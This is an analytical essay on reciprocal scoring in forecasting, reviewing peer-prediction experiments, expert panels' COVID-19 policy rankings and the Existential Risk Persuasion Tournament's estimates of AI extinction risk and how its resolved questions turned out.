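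The published instructions are also inconsistent. A later page, labelled for the control arm only, mentions prizes for the five "most successful" participants and the chance to enter further competitions, which contradicts the earlier page about a lottery. The label may be a mistake, but if the control arm saw that page, some of its members had a reason to try harder, and the experiment would have understated the benefit of scoring.

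Telling people that a scoring system rewards honesty can change their answers. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because it works even if respondents don't know how the scoring works or whether it exists. He describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. The hypothetical figure was only 47% among people who had been assured that the scoring system rewarded the truth.

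Participants in Study 1 likewise forecast before receiving any scores, so reciprocal scoring could affect them only through what they had read about it. The study could have included a fourth arm with the same training, invitation and plea for accuracy, but with prizes drawn by lottery. If that group had done as well as the reciprocal arm, the organisers would not have needed to assemble a panel.

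### Other experiments on scoring against peers

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Study 1. The most similar result comes from *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. According to Lehmann, forecasts of unlikely events were significantly more accurate with proxy scoring than without incentives, and about as accurate as with the Brier score. This is encouraging because many of the questions people want to use reciprocal scoring for are about rare disasters. But Karger and Tetlock co-wrote the paper, so its support isn't fully independent.

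The box-office experiment that preceded Study 1 was less favourable to reciprocal scoring. Court and colleagues (2018) rewarded participants for coming close to the median guess of an Australian film's takings. Lehmann reports that the guesses were better than random, but that the same people were much more accurate on other questions where their reward depended on the true figure. Those questions may have been easier, and it is unclear how well participants understood that they were meant to match one another.

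Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) ran a cleaner test of effort, using a method called peer betting, in which people bet on one another's answers. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could guess straight away or first do as many unpaid tasks as they liked, each of which showed them a marble drawn from the correct box. The experimenters explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. Lehmann reports that people betting on the true answer did the most tasks, those betting on their peers did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest. Extra effort also made their answers more accurate.

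This suggests that rewards for agreement motivate people, though less than rewards for being right. Study 1 found about the same effort under both kinds of reward, but it used cruder measures and its instructions pushed both groups towards accuracy. Peer betting doesn't use a panel's median, so the result may not apply to reciprocal scoring. In a separate study, a closely related betting market made people no more truthful than a flat fee did.

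Markets that settle on their own prices have produced mixed results. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) proposed that traders would take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing they can all expect one another to notice. They found in a laboratory experiment that people could trade on such a market much as they would on an ordinary one. A second paper with the same main title, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), reported that the two kinds of market were practically equivalent in average accuracy.

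The traders in the 2020 experiment used play money to predict the share of black balls in an urn, and each saw a few balls drawn. Lehmann points out that very few of them passed the comprehension check. They may not have realised that the market would settle on its own closing price, which would explain why they traded as usual. Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three self-settling designs with an ordinary market and found all three slightly less accurate. Their study had only 78 participants, and on yes-or-no questions the traders in the self-settling markets did no better than chance, so they had little knowledge for any design to reveal.

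Researchers have also calculated peer-based scores for old tournaments, to see whether they identify the best forecasters before the outcomes are known. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) combined proxy scores on open questions with ordinary scores on settled ones. By Lehmann's account, the combination predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their past records alone, although the proxy scores were very informative in one dataset and barely informative in the other. He warns against treating such studies as evidence about incentives. The forecasters in those tournaments were trying to predict outcomes and might have answered differently if they had been trying to predict each other.

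Peer prediction failed most clearly in an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014). In each round, online workers saw one of two signals and reported which one they had seen, with the possible payments displayed. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. The incentive made them tell the truth less often than a control group that received a fixed fee.

Lehmann notes that the game made cheating unusually easy. It also favoured the flat fee, because telling the truth took no work, unlike forecasting. Even so, the workers had time to learn, unlike the participants in Study 1, who forecast once, without feedback, and couldn't find out whether a lazier strategy would have paid as well. Professional forecasters who enter one reciprocal-scoring tournament after another would have that chance.

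## Use on questions without answers: COVID-19 policy and extinction risk

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to rank policies against COVID-19 by how many American lives each would save. In their Study 2, they asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, because ordinary conditional questions can be badly misleading.

Suppose a severe epidemic and a mild one are equally likely, and would kill 400,000 and 200,000 people without a mask mandate. A mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case. The government has an 80% chance of imposing one if the epidemic is severe and a 20% chance if it is mild. A forecaster who knows all this would give these answers:

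| Question | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| If the government imposes a mandate | 324,000 |
| If it doesn't | 240,000 |
| If a mandate took effect immediately, whatever the epidemic | 270,000 |
| With no assumption about the mandate | 282,000 |

The first two answers suggest that a mandate would increase deaths by 84,000. Karger and colleagues used the other two questions, which suggest it would save 12,000 lives. That is less than the 30,000 it would save compared with no mandate, because the last forecast already allows for a 50% chance of a mandate. They acknowledge this and suggest that organisers could add a forecast that assumes the government doesn't act immediately. Their estimates therefore show the effect of a policy beyond what governments and the public were likely to do anyway.

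### The policy rankings

Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records, 22 of whom were in the final sample. The forecasters predicted total American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then deaths in 2020 under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies. They had two weeks and worked alone for the first four days. After that, they could use message boards and see their own team's median, but the teams had no contact with each other.

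The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0). The pooled forecasts favoured a bundle of a federal mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks for everyone, which was expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year (48,000 according to an appendix). The separate estimates for the three measures add up to about 65,000, so the forecasters expected the measures' effects to overlap. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last.

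Karger and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the method gives stable results, but both teams had access to the same studies. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had looked into the evidence himself and thought the best paper was by Brauner and colleagues. He wouldn't have been too impressed if the forecasters had reached the same conclusions, because they could have found the same paper and reported its results. Two teams that did this would agree whether or not the paper was right, as the theory of public information predicts.

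Later research supports parts of the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas in Europe that found restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. Monrad was an author of both the European study and the paper by Karger and colleagues, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

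The forecasters also ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones. Alexander suggests that the scientists measured the effect of adding an order to narrower restrictions, while the forecasters estimated its total effect.

### Checking the forecasts against actual deaths

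Nobody can check the policy forecasts directly, but the two baseline questions did resolve:

| | Median forecast | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | 333,000 | 450,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The forecasters were too optimistic in both years. The 2020 total fell within their range, but for 2021 they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, and the country passed that number with three months of the year left. Karger and colleagues point out that other projections for 2020 were similar as late as September. This is a fair defence, but it is also consistent with the worry that everyone was relying on the same models. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who matched the other team's mistaken forecast would still have won the full prize.

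The ranking of policies could be right even though the totals were too low. If the best bundle prevented a fixed share of deaths, the forecasts imply a share of about 17%, or about 64,000 lives at the actual 2020 death toll.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed the forecasters anonymously. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Respondents could give several reasons:

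- seven had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate;
- five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would respond;
- four thought the other team might be biased;
- three thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

The most common reason was also the easiest to act on, because the platform displayed the team's median. Karger and colleagues describe the average gap between belief and report, 15%, as minimal. But a 15% shift in forecasters' death totals would be about 42,000 deaths, nearly as many as the best bundle was expected to prevent. If forecasters shifted the baseline and policy forecasts together, most of the error would cancel out.

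### The 2022 proposal for existential risk

In their 2022 proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues planned to use the method, which they called shadowing in this setting, on threats to humanity's survival. Whenever forecasters answered a question that would take years to resolve, they would also predict the other team's median, which organisers could check at once. Karger and colleagues expected the accuracy of these predictions to decline more slowly as the horizon lengthened, because people are more careful when they expect feedback soon.

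They also wanted to find near-term events that would help people judge the risk of distant catastrophes. A panel would forecast the catastrophe twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't. The event's "evidence ratio" is the gap between the two average forecasts, divided by the typical spread of opinion within each. Suppose the panel puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 8% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and at 2% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 points. The ratio is 6/3 = 2. It would be close to zero for an unrelated event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series.

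In a persuasion tournament, teams would earn credit for explanations that moved other forecasters' predictions closer to the eventual outcome. Finally, teams would judge policies, as in Study 2, by estimating how much each would reduce the probability of a catastrophe per dollar spent. Karger and colleagues concede that teams may converge because they share a misconception. They consider this more serious for policy questions, where there is no outcome to check their answers against.

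Under the proposal, any score based on other people's opinions should be trusted only if it reduces noise or bias in forecasts or helps predict real outcomes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030.

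In Study 2, a forecaster gave one number, which served as both her own estimate and her prediction of the other team's. In the XPT, she gave her own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and her reciprocal score depended on those predictions. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 20% could say so and still predict that the others would say 0.5%, so she had no reason to hide her view. But the score gave her no direct reason to make her own long-run forecast accurate. It rewarded her for understanding what other people thought, which might or might not improve her own judgement.

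The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The "best predictors" are the fifth of each group who most accurately predicted other people's forecasts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
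| All AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Best predictors among AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion. Reciprocal scoring gave participants a reason to learn the other group's arguments, but not to accept them. Some participants later recalled that people were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met, and doubted that written comments could settle such complicated disagreements.

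### Does predicting others well indicate good judgement?

Within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. Hadshar writes that if people with this skill are also more accurate in general, the lower estimates deserve more weight, but she cautions that the evidence for long-range forecasts is insufficient.

The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement. Suppose each superforecaster assumes that the others agree with her. The group's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Someone who believes 0.01% would miss the median by 0.37 percentage points, and someone who believes 5% would miss it by 4.62. If organisers square the errors, as in the 2021 studies, the penalties are about 0.14 and 21. A person with a very low estimate can't miss by much, because probabilities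 can't go below zero. The best scores therefore go to people near or below the median, although nobody has shown any skill at predicting the others.

This explanation fits the experts less well. They had to predict both groups' views, so an expert who assumed that everyone agreed with her would have predicted best if her own view was about 1.7%, halfway between the two medians. The five AI experts who predicted best had a median of only 0.24%, but in a group that small the median is just one person's answer.

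Karger and colleagues found that people who were especially worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. These people may have assumed that others shared their views, or they may have been worse at weighing evidence. Karger and colleagues lean towards a version of the second explanation, in which people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback. They support this by noting that the same people made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

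Familiarity may explain some of the difference between the groups. According to Hadshar, superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores because they were better at predicting one another, but they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know one another's habits.

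The best argument for trusting the score is that it seems to correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. Hadshar mentions evidence of this, and studies of older tournaments found that similar scores helped to identify good forecasters. But this supports the lower estimates of extinction risk only if people who are accurate on short-range questions also tend to give lower estimates.

### The first resolved questions

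By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. General forecasting skill therefore doesn't seem to explain why people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates.

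However, the resolved questions were a weak test of skill. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, and individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall.

They differed more on AI. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Three of the measures were benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems. The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

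The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both green technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on green technology but less accurate on AI.

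This is a problem for using superforecasters as the standard on questions about AI. If the organisers had paid people in 2022 for matching the superforecasters' 2.3% on the olympiad question, a forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of about 2,275, and a forecast of 0% a penalty of about 5. Taking the median does not remove a mistake that most of the panel shares. A panel of AI experts would have been a better target on this question, though still a poor one.

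The choice of panel can also change a policy recommendation. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) used XPT forecasts to ask whether speeding up science would do more harm than good by making engineered pandemics possible sooner. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but agreement within each group doesn't show which group is right.

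More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. Researchers can then check whether the people who best predicted others' forecasts in 2022 were also better at forecasting eight years ahead. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
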